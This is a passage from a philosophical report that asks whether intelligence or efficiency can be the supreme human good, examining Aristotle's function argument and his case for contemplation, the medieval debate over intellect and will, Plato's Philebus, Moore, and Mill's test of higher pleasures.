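# Whether intelligence or efficiency can be the supreme human good

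## What it means to call one good supreme

The supreme good, in Latin *summum bonum*, is the good that ranks above every other in a human life. Greek philosophers made the search for it central to ethics, and the candidates have included pleasure, virtue, knowledge and the love of God. One old and influential tradition holds that the supreme good is reason, or some activity of the intellect, and concludes that the best life is the one that uses this capacity most. Critics reply that no single capacity can be supreme, since love, dependence on other people and the limits of a human life are part of living well. Fewer people openly defend efficiency as the supreme good, but a person who judges every activity by how much it produces for the time and effort it takes treats efficiency as supreme.

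There may be no supreme good. Thomas Hobbes, in the seventeenth century, denied that a greatest good exists and described happiness as desire moving from one object to the next. Hardie (1965), in *The Final Good in Aristotle's Ethics*, quotes him against Aristotle's view that a sensible person has a single target. Whether Hobbes was right depends partly on what he was denying, because "supreme" has at least four easily confused senses.

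### Final and instrumental goods

A woman buys a bus ticket to cross town, where an old friend is cooking supper. If someone asks her what the supper is for, she may answer that it isn't for anything; it is just a good way to spend an evening. The ticket is an instrumental good, worth having for what it brings, and the supper is a final good, worth having for its own sake. Many things are both. If she liked walking and had gone on foot, the walk would have been worth taking both for itself and for getting her to supper. An instrumental good can also matter more than a final one, as insulin matters more to a diabetic than any number of pleasant evenings.

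The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) argues that if one thing takes its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, the explanation must eventually reach something that is good in its own right. Aristotle argued similarly that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, the series would go on forever and our desire would be empty. Hardie points out that this shows only that people must want at least one thing for itself, not that every chain of reasons ends at the same thing. The woman's evening could easily include several things she wants for themselves, such as the friendship, the food and the gossip.

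Many writers say "intrinsic" where they mean "final". The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard separated the two in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983). Something has final value if it is valuable as an end rather than as a means, and intrinsic value if it has its value in itself rather than getting it from elsewhere. A woman may treasure her grandmother's ring for its own sake, though an identical ring from a shop would mean nothing to her, so the ring's value depends on its history as well as its internal properties. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value* (1999), list several philosophers who accept that some final values are not intrinsic. So a thing can be worth having for its own sake and still depend on something outside it for its value.

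### Four senses of "supreme"

The strongest claim one can make for a good is that it is the *sole final good*, meaning that everything else is worth having only for its sake. Hedonists say this of pleasure. They are wrong if there is even one other final good, and the philosopher William Frankena listed many candidates, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The philosopher G. E. Moore objected that a hedonist must prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, beauty and moral qualities, which he thought absurd. The same test gives a result that seems equally absurd for intelligence, since a world of pure intellect without affection or joy would have to be better than a world with both and slightly less intelligence.

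A good may instead be the *ultimate end*, the thing for whose sake people do everything else. Aristotle's highest good is of this type. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, we want it for itself, we do not want it for the sake of anything further, and we want all other goods for its sake. Aristotle says that we choose honour, pleasure, reason and every virtue for themselves, but also for the sake of happiness. Someone who wants to make reason the highest good therefore has to show that happiness consists in using it.

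Hardie found two different ideas in Aristotle's ultimate end. An inclusive end is a whole plan of life, the orderly achievement of the various things a person cares about. A dominant end is one of those things, set over the rest, as political ambition was for Disraeli. Aristotle leans towards the inclusive idea when he says that happiness cannot be one good among others, because adding even the smallest further good would then improve it. He leans towards the dominant idea when he identifies the best life with philosophy. Hardie thought Aristotle had confused the two, though Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, defends him against the charge. If the ultimate end is inclusive, intelligence can only be a part of it, perhaps a large one.

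The third possibility is an *overriding good*, which wins whenever it conflicts with another. A person can accept that such a good exists while agreeing that friendship and pleasure are worth having for themselves. Immanuel Kant's *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals* makes a claim of this sort for the good will, roughly the settled choice to do what is right because it is right. Kant ranks the good will far above anything it could achieve for our inclinations, even for all of them together. In the strictest form of such a ranking, called lexical priority, any gain in the higher good, however small, outweighs every loss in the lower ones, however large. Hardie's reply to the dominant reading of Aristotle is really a reply to this kind of ranking. He wrote that gaining one object by giving up all the others "would be too high a price to pay even for philosophy."

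Finally, a good may be the *condition of other goods*, so that without it they are not good at all. The standard example is Kant's good will, which he says is the only thing good without qualification. He lists intelligence first among the gifts that fail this test, followed by wit, judgement, courage, riches, health and happiness. All of them can become harmful in someone with a bad will. A villain's coolness, for example, makes him more dangerous and more repellent.

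Korsgaard describes the relation between the supreme good and other goods as one of justification, not causation. Nobody can think without oxygen, but oxygen is not what makes thinking worthwhile. We can ask of any end whether it was worth pursuing, and if the answer depends on some further condition, we can ask about that condition too, until we reach something whose worth depends on nothing else. She calls this the source of value. Her example of a conditional end is reading detective stories in the evening. People read them for pleasure, so the reading is an end, but only given that human beings tire and need to relax. Nobody would choose to be born in order to read detective stories. On her interpretation, Aristotle and Kant agree that the series must end in something but disagree about what. For Aristotle it is contemplation, the active grasp of truths already known. For Kant it is the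 good will. He denies that it could be knowledge, because if the world had no worth to begin with, it would not acquire any because somebody understood it.

If a good is the sole final good, it is also supreme in two of the other senses. For example, if everything else matters only as a means to pleasure, then pleasure is the end of everything worth doing, and no other good can outweigh it. But a good can be supreme in another sense without being the sole final good. Happiness can be the ultimate end while other goods remain final, and the good will can be the condition on which happiness is good without making happiness a mere means. An argument that a good is supreme in one sense therefore needs an extra premise to show that it is supreme in a stronger sense, and in disputes about the intellect that premise often goes unstated.

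### First without being the whole

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant warned that a further ambiguity in the word *summum* could cause needless disputes. It can mean supreme, or subject to no higher condition. It can also mean complete (his translator writes "perfect"), or a whole that is not part of any larger whole of the same kind. Kant argued that virtue is the supreme good because it makes a person worthy of happiness and is subject to no higher condition. But he held that it is not the complete good, because finite beings also need happiness.

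Kant imagines a rational being with unlimited power, looking on impartially at someone who needs happiness and deserves it. He thinks such a being could not want that person to go without, so a world containing only virtue would lack something that reason approves. The complete good therefore includes both virtue and happiness, but virtue ranks first because happiness is good in every respect only when the person has behaved rightly.

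Kant set this against two ancient schools. The Stoics held that virtue was the whole good and that happiness was the awareness of having it, while the Epicureans held that happiness was the whole good and that virtue was the sensible way of getting it. Kant thought both schools forced two different things into one. Dyck and Allore, in *Reason and the Idea of the Highest Good*, reconstruct his argument that reason, looking for something unconditioned in practical life, arrives at two separate ideas, virtue and an ideal of happiness, and then has to join them. Kleingeld, in *Kant on ‘Good’, the Good, and the Duty to Promote the Highest Good*, reports that many readers regard the account as a failure, partly because a duty to make people happy in proportion to their virtue would seem to turn everyone into a moral judge. Since that difficulty concerns what we must do to bring about the complete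 good, a reader can reject the duty and keep the distinction.

A critic who shows that a brilliant life without friends is missing something has shown that intelligence is not the complete good, but it might still be the first. Even if it does come first, that doesn't show that a person could do without the other goods. Aristotle himself thought that happiness also needs friends, resources and some luck.

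### Welfare, excellence and moral status

People who praise intelligence may be answering any of three questions. The first is what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is the question of welfare. The second is what makes someone an excellent example of a human being. The third is what gives a being moral status, so that its interests or rights count in their own right.

Something can contribute to a person's welfare without being good in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intrinsic value gives the example of a healthy villain, whose health is good for him even though an observer may still think it a bad thing that he has it. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, gives the similar example of an aspiring assassin. A steely heart and a steady aim are good for him, but nobody else has a reason to help him acquire them.

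Excellence, or being good of one's kind, is different again. Korsgaard observes that a good hammer's virtues refer to the person using it, since it is heavy enough to drive the nail and light enough for that person to swing. Similarly, a good teacher is clear and interesting, which benefits the students, but the teacher may be exhausted and lonely. So a superb human intellect might belong to someone whose life is going badly. Because being excellent and living well are distinct, Aristotle had to argue for a connection between them. His function argument holds that a human being lives well by doing well the thing that distinguishes humans from other living things.

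Moral status depends on neither intellectual achievement nor level of welfare. A newborn baby has no intellectual achievements and a dying man may have very little welfare left, but it is wrong to torture either of them. Kant did tie moral status to reason. In Korsgaard's account of him, rational nature is an end in itself because it confers value on the things we choose. But he meant the power to choose one's ends for reasons, which a person can have without being especially clever, so his view does not support ranking intelligence above other goods. Whether reason sets humans apart, whether cleverer people live better, and whether they matter more are separate questions, and answering yes to one does not establish the next.

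### The claims to be tested

Having a capacity is also different from using it. Aristotle says in *Nicomachean Ethics* that it makes a considerable difference whether we place the chief good in having something or in using it, because a man can keep his good state of mind while asleep and do nothing with it. If intelligence is the supreme good, then, it should be intelligence in use.

In this report, reason is the power to form beliefs and choose actions based on the grounds for them. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals across many situations, whatever the goals are. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge well which ends are worth pursuing and how to pursue them. Efficiency is the ratio of a chosen output to the input spent on it, so measuring it requires first choosing the output. A burglar can be intelligent and efficient, but on most accounts he cannot be practically wise.

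The claim that intelligence is the supreme good is about welfare. It means that exercising intelligence outranks every other good in a human life, so the best life is the one in which a person exercises it most. Defenders may argue that intelligence is the ultimate end or that other goods depend on it, but if their arguments are about reason or contemplation, they still have to show that the conclusion applies to intelligence.

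To call efficiency the supreme human good is to claim that getting more of a chosen output from a given input is valuable for its own sake and should take priority over any other good it conflicts with.

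## Aristotle's case for the life of the intellect

Aristotle argues for the life of reason in two stages. Early in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that living well consists in using reason well. Near the end, he argues that contemplation is the best use of reason and that a life devoted to it is the happiest. A reader can accept the first argument without accepting that contemplation is the best use of reason.

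### The function argument

Everyone agrees that the highest good is happiness, Aristotle says, but this is a platitude until we know what happiness is. In *Book 1* he tries to find out by asking what the function of a human being is. The Greek word, *ergon*, also means "work" or "task". His argument runs as follows:

1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well. A flute-player's good, as a flute-player, lies in playing well.
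2. Human beings have a function. Carpenters and shoemakers have one, and so do eyes, hands and feet, so it would be odd if a human being as a whole had none.
3. This function must be special to human beings. That rules out nutrition and growth, which we share with plants, and perception, which we share with horses and oxen.
4. What remains is an active life involving reason. It includes thinking, and it also includes being open to persuasion by reason.
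5. An excellent lyre-player does the same thing as any other lyre-player but does it well, and doing it well takes the virtue that belongs to the activity. "Virtue" here covers any quality that makes a thing good at its work.
6. So the human good consists in using the soul's rational powers virtuously. If there is more than one virtue, the activity must express "the best and most complete virtue". It also takes a complete life, since one swallow does not make a spring.

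The evidence for a human function is thin. Carpenters have a function because people need things built, and eyes have one because animals need to see, but a human being isn't *for* anything in this way. Hardie thought the idea of a human function indefensible because nobody designed human beings for a purpose. He took Aristotle to mean the characteristics that distinguish us from other living things. Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle's Function Argument*, defends Aristotle by reading "function" as how a thing does what it does. Plants, animals and people all feed themselves, for example, but people do it by deciding what to eat and whether it is worth cooking. On her reading, making rational choices is how human beings do things in general.

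In this argument, reason covers far more than intellectual work. A soldier whose fear yields to his judgement is living by reason, and so is a father who keeps his temper because he sees that the child meant no harm. Only the closing words about the best virtue could refer specifically to contemplation, and Aristotle does not explain them until the last book.

### Why contemplation comes first

Contemplation, in Aristotle's sense, is thinking about the basic principles of the universe when one already understands them. In *Book 10* he gives several reasons for calling this activity complete happiness.

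Aristotle begins by arguing that happiness should be activity in accordance with the highest virtue, which is the virtue of the best element in us. He takes this element to be the understanding, which seems to be our natural ruler and is either divine or the most divine thing we have. He adds that the understanding contemplates the best things anyone can know. But even if the understanding is our best part, the best life might also need the activity of our other parts.

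Aristotle adds that we can contemplate more continuously than we can do anything else, and that the pleasures of philosophy are wonderfully pure and stable. Both points favour contemplation if it is already a good thing to do, though a long and steady pleasure might still be worth less than a short one of another kind.

His next reason is self-sufficiency. A just person needs other people to treat justly, and a generous person needs someone to give to. A wise person can contemplate alone, though Aristotle admits that he may do it better with fellow-workers. In *Book 1*, however, Aristotle uses the same word differently. There he defines the self-sufficient as whatever on its own makes a life desirable and lacking in nothing, and he says that he means a life with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, not a solitary one. Christopher Shields, in a 2014 Routledge chapter, calls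 this an extremely demanding test and suggests that a good might pass it by including all the others. Contemplation passes the easier test of needing few other people, but a life with nothing else in it would lack too much to pass the test in *Book 1*.

Aristotle also says that contemplation alone seems to be loved for its own sake, because it produces nothing beyond itself, whereas practical action gets us something further. This assumes that a good is better if it has no further use. Plato had assumed the opposite. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the best type of good in the *Republic* is desirable both in itself and for its results. Plato's view seems more sensible, since a pleasant walk is no worse if it also gets someone to supper. Hardie suspected that Aristotle thought being useful was beneath the dignity of the most godlike activities.

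Aristotle's last reason is that the life of the intellect is leisurely. We are busy so that we can have leisure, and we make war so that we can live in peace. Only a murderous person would turn his friends into enemies in order to have battles. Aristotle thinks politics is similar, because the politician seeks power, reputation or the happiness of the citizens, which are all different from the political work itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that courage and justice are remedies, called for when something has gone wrong or might go wrong, so even someone who exercises them perfectly would prefer that there had been no need. This is probably Aristotle's best argument, but he compares the life of the intellect with activities that are easy to rank below it. An evening of music or conversation with friends is leisurely too, and people want it for itself. Aristotle had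 argued a chapter earlier that we relax in order to get back to more important things, but that is only sometimes true.

Aristotle partly agrees that a life of pure contemplation is too high for human beings, since a person lives it not insofar as he is human but insofar as something divine is present in him. But he rejects the advice that mortals should think only about mortal things. He says we should "make ourselves immortal" as much as we can, and strain every nerve to live in accordance with the best thing in us, even though it is small in bulk. He means that a philosopher can do something similar to a god's uninterrupted thinking until bodily needs or household duties interrupt him, not that he will live forever.

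Aristotle then claims that the understanding is what each person really is, because it is the ruling and better part, so he thinks it would be strange to choose the life of something else over one's own. Within a few lines, he describes contemplation as both more than human and the most human activity. Hardie summed up Aristotle's position as the view that man is truly human only when he is more than human.

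### Contemplation alone, or a life of many goods

Hardie's complaint that Aristotle had confused an inclusive end with a dominant one set the terms of a debate that continues today. As Reece explains in *Aristotle on Happiness, Virtue, and Wisdom*, most of the *Ethics* is about such things as courage, justice, generosity and friendship, so readers expect happiness to consist in exercising all the virtues and are surprised when Aristotle identifies it with contemplation in the last book. One scholar found this so unlike Aristotle that he took it for a joke at the expense of the earlier philosopher Anaxagoras.

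J. L. Ackrill, writing in 1974, found the inclusive view more plausible, on which happiness is a whole made up of activities worth choosing for themselves. He compared these activities to putting in golf. Someone who is putting is already playing golf, though there is more to golf than putting. Similarly, acting justly is part of being happy, rather than a means to happiness later on. Supporters can cite Aristotle's remark that wisdom produces happiness as health does, not as medicine does, because it is a part of virtue as a whole. They can also cite his statement that no further good could improve happiness, which resembles an argument Plato had used for a life that mixes pleasure with wisdom.

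Richard Kraut, in *Aristotle on the Human Good* (1989), argued that Aristotle does not contradict himself, because happiness in its perfect form is contemplation alone. Sihvola (1993), in *Why Does Contemplation Not Fit Well into Aristotle's Eudaimonia?*, explains that on this view many goods outside happiness are still desirable in themselves, and the happy person is bound to choose them. A philosopher can love his friends for their own sake even if his happiness does not consist in having them. Kraut's reading gets considerable support from the first book, where Aristotle says that happiness is the best activities, or one of them, the best one. Sihvola observes that this sentence makes no sense if "the best one" means all of them together.

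Much of the dispute is about what the Greek word *teleios* means in the conclusion of the function argument. If it means "complete", the most *teleios* virtue may be the whole set of virtues, but if it means "final" or "end-like", that virtue seems to be theoretical wisdom. Ackrill objected that nothing in the premises justifies singling out theoretical wisdom, because the human function covers everything reason does, including its guidance of the emotions. Baker (2021), in *A Monistic Conclusion to Aristotle's Ergon Argument*, lists many later scholars who agree with Ackrill, but thinks they misread the argument by assuming that doing well as a human being is the same as the human good. Baker takes the human good to be the best thing a human being can achieve, so the words about the best virtue add a further requirement. On his reading, the best virtue has to be a single virtue, but he allows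 that it could in principle be a compound that arises from all the others together. His defence therefore supports contemplation only if there is some further reason to rank theoretical wisdom first.

Some scholars compromise by reading Aristotle as recognising two kinds of happiness, a perfect kind for people able to contemplate and a lesser kind for people who lead good practical lives. Aristotle does call the political life happy in a secondary way. But Reece reports that the other camps find the compromise hard to believe, since Aristotle set out to find one highest good and gives no hint of a second kind of happiness until the last book. Sihvola concludes that the ambiguity runs through the whole work and may have been deliberate. Aristotle may have wanted to defend apparently useless study in a community that cared mostly about practical results.

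Even on Kraut's reading, contemplation is the ultimate end but not the only final good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemplation also does not always override other claims, since the philosopher needs the ethical virtues and may sometimes owe it to his community to leave philosophy and serve the city.

### Objections to the function argument

An activity is not good just because only human beings do it. Bernard Williams argued in *Morality* (1972) that we could equally well distinguish human beings by their making fire, killing things for fun or "having sexual intercourse without regard to season" (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). He also observed that people can put distinctively human abilities to bad uses, and that being helplessly in love is as distinctively human as approving rationally of someone's character. It is therefore hard to see why distinctiveness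 would give reason priority over passion.

An Aristotelian can answer the examples of fire-making and killing for fun with Korsgaard's account of function. People make fires for reasons, and they can ask whether a hunt is worth the cruelty, so reason is present in the way they do all these things and is not just one more human peculiarity. Reason can also be used badly, but Aristotle says that the human good is reason used *well*, and he would deny that a swindler uses it well. This reply depends on his account of the virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common complaint that the function argument is too general to show that justice or courage, as people ordinarily understand them, are among the skills that living well requires. Aristotle may not have thought he had to show this, since his audience had been brought up well and already valued such things.

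Helpless love is harder for Aristotle to account for. He can say that love, like fear, belongs to the part of us that listens to reason, but a person who is helplessly in love isn't listening, and many people would not want to have missed the experience.

Aristotle's gods raise another difficulty. He excludes growth and perception from the human function because other living things share them. By the same rule he should exclude contemplation, since the gods contemplate too, and do it better than we do. The natural reply is that he was comparing human beings only with plants and animals, which don't contemplate. Broadie (2016), in *Aristotle Through Lenses from Bernard Williams*, describes theoretical excellence as godlike but still, for Aristotle, a thoroughly human ideal. This keeps contemplation within the human function but doesn't make it the highest part, because planning a life and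 keeping promises also separate us from animals. They separate us from the gods as well, since Aristotle thought it absurd to imagine gods making contracts and returning deposits. If being peculiar to humans is what matters, practical reason has the better claim. Hardie reached a similar view on different grounds. He wrote that some people have very little capacity for theory, and that human beings are set apart less by a gift for metaphysics than by the ability to plan their lives.

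P. Glassen objected in 1957 that Aristotle had confused the goodness of a thing with the good of a thing. The premises of the function argument are about what a good human being does, but the conclusion is supposed to be about what is good *for* a human being. A good sheepdog runs up hillsides in the rain, but we can still ask whether this is good for the dog. A blog post, *aristotle and immoralism* (2005), reports that David Bostock seems to think the objection identifies the most serious flaw in the *Ethics*, while others are not bothered by it at all.

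Korsgaard, in *The Human Good*, uses function to connect being good of a kind with having things that are good for one. A radio is a good radio if it has the properties that let it pick up electromagnetic waves and make them audible, and something is good for the radio if it tends to keep the radio able to do this. Living things were not made to serve anyone, but Aristotle can say that their function is to maintain their own form, as an animal does by feeding itself. This somewhat weakens the sheepdog example, because the dog's functioning as an animal serves the dog, even though its herding serves the farmer.

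A man who dies for his friends does what an excellent human being would do, but he loses the complete life that Aristotle says happiness requires. Aristotle replies that the man would rather have intense pleasure briefly than mild enjoyment for years, and would give up many trivial actions for a single great one. Hardie thought this comparison was unfair, because there is no reason to suppose that the man would have had only mild enjoyments and a humdrum life if he had lived.

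Aristotle gives a version of the argument in the *Eudemian Ethics* that doesn't rely on the human function. Lee, in *The Function Argument in the Eudemian Ethics*, reconstructs it as a series of divisions. Goods are either in the soul or outside it, and those in the soul are better. Of the goods in the soul, activities are better than the states or capacities they express. The best activity expresses the best state, which is virtue. Since happiness is the best of the goods open to us, it must be the activity of virtue. Aristotle asks throughout what is good for human beings, so he doesn't have to infer this from a claim about what makes someone a good human being. He does have to assume that goods in the soul are better than all others, mainly on the ground that everyone thinks so. He concludes that happiness is the activity of *complete* virtue in a complete life, and Sihvola takes complete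 virtue to include all the specifically human virtues, those of character as well as those of intellect. The version of the argument that best withstands Glassen's objection therefore gives contemplation no special place.

### Contemplation and problem-solving

Even if all of these objections fail and contemplation is the highest human activity, this would be weak support for the claim that intelligence is the supreme good. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals, and contemplation has no goal to reach. An astronomer trying to work out why a planet's path bends can contemplate, in Aristotle's sense, only once he knows the answer. Aristotle thinks that people who have knowledge pass their time more pleasantly than people who are looking for it, and the French commentators Gauthier and Jolif remark that Aristotle's ideal contemplative would never study or discover anything.

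Aristotle also describes something closer to the modern idea of intelligence. He says that when people deliberate, they take an end for granted and work back to the means, much as a geometer works back from a figure he wants to construct to the first step in constructing it. But this practical thinking aims at something beyond itself and is often unleisurely, so it fails the tests of finality and leisure by which he ranks contemplation highest. He calls the mere ability to find means to any end "cleverness", and he does not count it as a virtue.

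Hardie thought Aristotle was wrong about the pleasures of discovery. A golfer plays to win, but if he loses he doesn't feel that the day was wasted. Doing crossword puzzles may be a waste of time, Hardie wrote, but it would be a greater waste if we never failed to finish them. God's thinking may be perfect without making any progress, but human beings need to solve problems, learn new things and be surprised. This seems right, and it brings the intellectual life closer to what scientists and puzzle-solvers enjoy. But it also takes away Aristotle's reasons for ranking that life above all others. He thought contemplation was best because it was restful, complete and like the activity of a god. Working on a hard problem is a great pleasure, as golf is, but it is none of these things.

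### Intellect and will

Medieval Christian philosophers had a further reason to care which human capacity was highest. They believed that the final human good was union with God in the next life, but disagreed about whether people are united with God chiefly by knowing him or by loving him. They treated this as a question about two powers of the soul: the intellect, which grasps what is true, and the will, which desires, chooses and loves what is good.

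In the *Summa Theologiae*, the thirteenth-century Dominican friar Thomas Aquinas argues that the intellect is a higher power than the will when the two are considered in themselves, because its object is simpler and more general. The will wants some good thing, while the intellect grasps the idea of goodness that makes the thing worth wanting. He also argues that happiness cannot consist essentially in an act of will. A greedy man does not get money just by wanting it. He has to obtain it, and then he enjoys it. Similarly, we desire God while he is absent and delight in him once he is present, but the will does not make him present. For Aquinas, the intellect does this by seeing God directly in heaven.

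Aquinas still holds that the intellect is superior in general, but he then concedes an exception for its most important object. In this life, he argues, it is better to love God than to know him. When we know something, it comes into the mind in a form the mind can hold, but when we love something, we are drawn to it as it is in itself. It is therefore better to know a thing lower than the soul, such as a stone, than to love it, because the stone exists in a higher way in the mind than in itself. If a thing is higher than the soul, loving it is better, because knowledge reduces it to what our minds can hold. A peasant who loves God and cannot read may be nearer to him than a learned theologian who does not love him.

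John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who died in 1308, thought that the will was the higher power without this qualification. One of his reasons was that the will directs the intellect, since we can decide to think about a problem or stop thinking about it. Aquinas's followers could reply that the will depends on the intellect, because nobody can love what he has no knowledge of. Scotus accepted that willing needs knowledge but held that the intellect serves the will as a lamp-bearer serves his master, who needs the light to walk at night but still ranks above him.

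Scotus also argued from freedom. A person who understands a proof cannot help seeing that the conclusion is true, so the intellect has no choice about what it accepts. The will, however, can choose a thing, reject it or do neither. Aristotle had said that a rational power, unlike a natural one, can produce opposite results, as medical knowledge can produce both health and disease. Scotus concluded that by this standard the will is more truly rational than the intellect. This gave him an answer to the argument about the greedy man. Aquinas had held that the will can only desire what is absent and delight in what is present. Scotus replied that we can also actively love someone who is present, for that person's own sake, and that the delight comes afterwards. He thought that happiness consisted chiefly in loving God in this way.

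His simplest argument relies on an old principle that the better a thing is, the worse its corruption. Hating God is worse than not knowing him, so loving God must be better than knowing him. Both men believed in fallen angels, whose intellects were far more powerful than any human's and whose wills had turned against God. Nobody thought their intelligence made them better off than an ignorant person who loved God.

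## Whether intelligence would be enough on its own

The fallen angels had intelligence without goodness. More than sixteen centuries before Scotus, Plato asked what would be wrong with a life that had intelligence but no enjoyment. In his *Philebus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925), Socrates argues with Protarchus, who has taken over the defence of pleasure from Philebus. Philebus thinks enjoyment is the good for all living beings, while Socrates thinks wisdom, memory, right opinion and true reasoning are better, at least for those capable of them.

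### The test in the *Philebus*

Socrates first gets Protarchus to agree that the good must be complete (Fowler writes "perfect") and sufficient, so that someone who has it needs nothing else. They also agree that every intelligent being must want it. Socrates then proposes examining a life of pleasure without wisdom and a life of wisdom without pleasure. If either life needs something more, its one ingredient is not the good.

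Protarchus says he would happily spend his whole life enjoying the greatest pleasures and would need nothing else. But Socrates points out that without a mind he would not know whether he was enjoying himself. Without memory he could not recall past pleasures, and without the power to calculate he could not look forward to future ones. Socrates says this would be the life of an oyster, and Protarchus is left speechless.

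Socrates then describes a life with wisdom, knowledge and a perfect memory of everything, but no pleasure or pain at all. Protarchus replies that neither life could seem desirable to him or, he thinks, to anyone else. He says everyone would prefer a life that combined pleasure and mind. Socrates concludes that neither of these is the good.

Socrates gives several reasons for rejecting the oyster's life, but Protarchus rejects the knower's life in a single sentence. If we take the description literally, it is hard to disagree with him. The knower remembers every summer of her life but was never glad of any of them. She follows a beautiful proof and gets no satisfaction from it, and she would not mind if her house burned down. Her knowledge could be very useful to other people, but it is difficult to see what would make her life good for *her*.

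A defender of the intellect may say that nobody has to live like this, because thinking is enjoyable. Aristotle thought philosophy had wonderfully pure pleasures. But if we would choose the thinker's life only because she enjoys it, intelligence is not enough on its own.

The test also supports intelligence less strongly than it seems to. In the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore asks whether we would value pleasure that we could never be conscious of. We probably wouldn't, and this explains much of what is wrong with the oyster's life. But a hedonist can fix this problem by adding awareness and some memory, which a dog has, so Socrates has not shown that the oyster needs a powerful mind.

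Philebus objects that Socrates's own candidate has failed too. Socrates accepts this about his own mind but not about the divine mind. This exception does little to support the claim that intelligence is the supreme *human* good. In *Rethinking the Contest Between Pleasure and Wisdom*, Vogt reads the dialogue as an attempt to find out which life is best for human beings, and the good human life as a kind of mixture.

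Later, Socrates considers which kinds of knowledge a person needs. He imagines a man who understands the divine circle and sphere but knows nothing of the circles and rules that people use to build houses. Protarchus calls this a "ridiculous state of intellect". So even in the intellectual part of a good life, the highest knowledge is not enough without the more ordinary kinds.

Socrates still wants to know whether mind or pleasure deserves more credit for making the mixed life good. He decides that the mixture is good because of its beauty, proportion and truth, and he asks which of the two is more like these. Protarchus thinks that mind wins easily. He calls pleasure the greatest of impostors, says that nothing is more immoderate, and adds that people are ashamed of the most intense pleasures and keep them for the night. The discussion ends with this ranking:

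1. measure, moderation and fitness
2. proportion, beauty, completeness and sufficiency
3. mind and wisdom
4. the sciences, the arts and true opinion
5. pure pleasures, which involve no pain, such as those that accompany knowledge

Intelligence therefore comes third. The first two places go to qualities that a life has when its ingredients are well combined, so intelligence could still be the best of the ingredients. Plato has Socrates call it ten thousand times closer than pleasure to the winner. But intelligence ranks this high because it resembles measure and proportion, and people do not always use their intelligence in a measured way. A scholar who works until midnight every day and hardly knows his children is as immoderate as a drunkard. If measure comes first, his life would be better with less intellectual activity.

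### Adding one good to another

Aristotle turns Plato's test into a general rule. The mathematician Eudoxus argued that pleasure must be the good because it makes any other good more worth choosing. Acting justly, for example, is better with pleasure than without it. Aristotle replies that this shows only that pleasure is *a* good, since any good is more worth choosing together with another good than alone. He credits Plato with using the same kind of argument against pleasure. A pleasant life is better with wisdom than without it, but nothing we could add to the good would make it more desirable, so pleasure cannot be the good.

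Aristotle points out that the rule applies to any other candidate. If a life of brilliant intellectual work would be better with one close friend in it, that work is not the supreme good. His own candidate, contemplation, faces the same difficulty unless happiness includes other goods.

Intelligence could still rank first without being the complete good, as virtue does for Kant. Someone can agree that friendship improves a thinker's life and still believe that no amount of friendship could make up for losing the ability to think.

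Moore thought that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. On his view, we can't measure how much a good is worth by how much better a life becomes when we add it. Suppose that knowledge without pleasure is worth 1, pleasure without knowledge is worth 3, and a life with both is worth 12. Adding pleasure to the life of knowledge raises its value by 11, although pleasure alone is worth only 3. The other 8 comes from having them together, and it would be arbitrary to credit it all to pleasure or all to knowledge.

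Economists call a similar idea complementarity. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example in *Millian Superiorities* (2005): a knife may be more useful than a fork, but if you already have a knife, a fork is more useful than a second knife. They say Moore's insight was that things we value for their own sake can complement each other in the same way.

The rule about additions still holds despite Moore's objection. If adding a friend makes a life better, the life was not complete, however we account for the improvement. But the objection does give us reason not to use the *Philebus* too hastily against intelligence. Even if the unfeeling knower's life is worth nothing, knowledge might still contribute a great deal to the life of someone who can enjoy it.

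Some philosophers hold a view of this kind about knowledge. They think it has no value alone, but that when someone enjoys it, both the knowledge and the enjoyment add value. Crisp (1997), in a guidebook to John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, finds such views puzzling. If knowledge can add value beyond the pleasure it gives, it is not clear why it should add none when the pleasure is missing. We know why a left shoe is little use without the right one, but nobody has given a comparable explanation for knowledge and pleasure.

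### Mill's judges

The claim that intelligence outranks other goods is easier to defend without the further claim that it is the only good. Mill's argument is the usual starting point, although he was a hedonist. His predecessor Jeremy Bentham had measured the value of a pleasure by its length and intensity. Mill thought that quality mattered too, and that the pleasures of the intellect were of higher quality than those of the body.

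Mill says we should find out which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. If all or almost all of them prefer one, regardless of any feeling that they ought to, it is the more valuable. If they would not give it up for any quantity of the other, its superiority in quality makes quantity almost irrelevant. Mill thinks it is better to be a dissatisfied Socrates than a satisfied fool, even if the fool disagrees, because the fool knows only his own kind of pleasure.

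Crisp explains that the judges' preferences are evidence that one pleasure is better than another, not what makes it better. Because the judges can be wrong, it is reasonable to go by the majority. The test is also less strange than it looks, since, as Mill points out, we have to rely on people with experience even to find out which of two pains is worse.

The judges may already be partial. Crisp says that to judge philosophy, a person must have enjoyed it properly. Someone who likes reading Hegel only because it reminds him of a beautiful lecturer doesn't qualify, and neither does someone who would read Hegel only if the alternative were staring out of the window. But the people who qualify are likely to be bookish. Alan Ryan objected that a philosopher who is a half-hearted sensualist cannot judge the attractions of debauchery, any more than a sensualist leafing through Hume can judge those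 of philosophy.

Crisp replies that this is true of some people but not everyone, since many philosophers he knows are perfectly capable of appreciating physical pleasures. He is less sure about Mill, whose upbringing may have made him the sort of half-hearted sensualist Ryan had in mind.

This reply is fair for a choice between an hour of Hegel and a glass of whisky, because plenty of people have enjoyed both, but it is much weaker for a choice between whole lives. Nobody has spent one life as a solitary scholar and another in a large, affectionate family. People who chose scholarship also shaped their tastes by choosing it, so they may prefer their lives just as people prefer the food they grew up with. Crisp admits that no judge has lived as a pig, but he thinks we have some idea of a pig's life because we also eat, sleep and play. But a scholar also has some idea of family life, and he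 can still be wrong about what he has missed.

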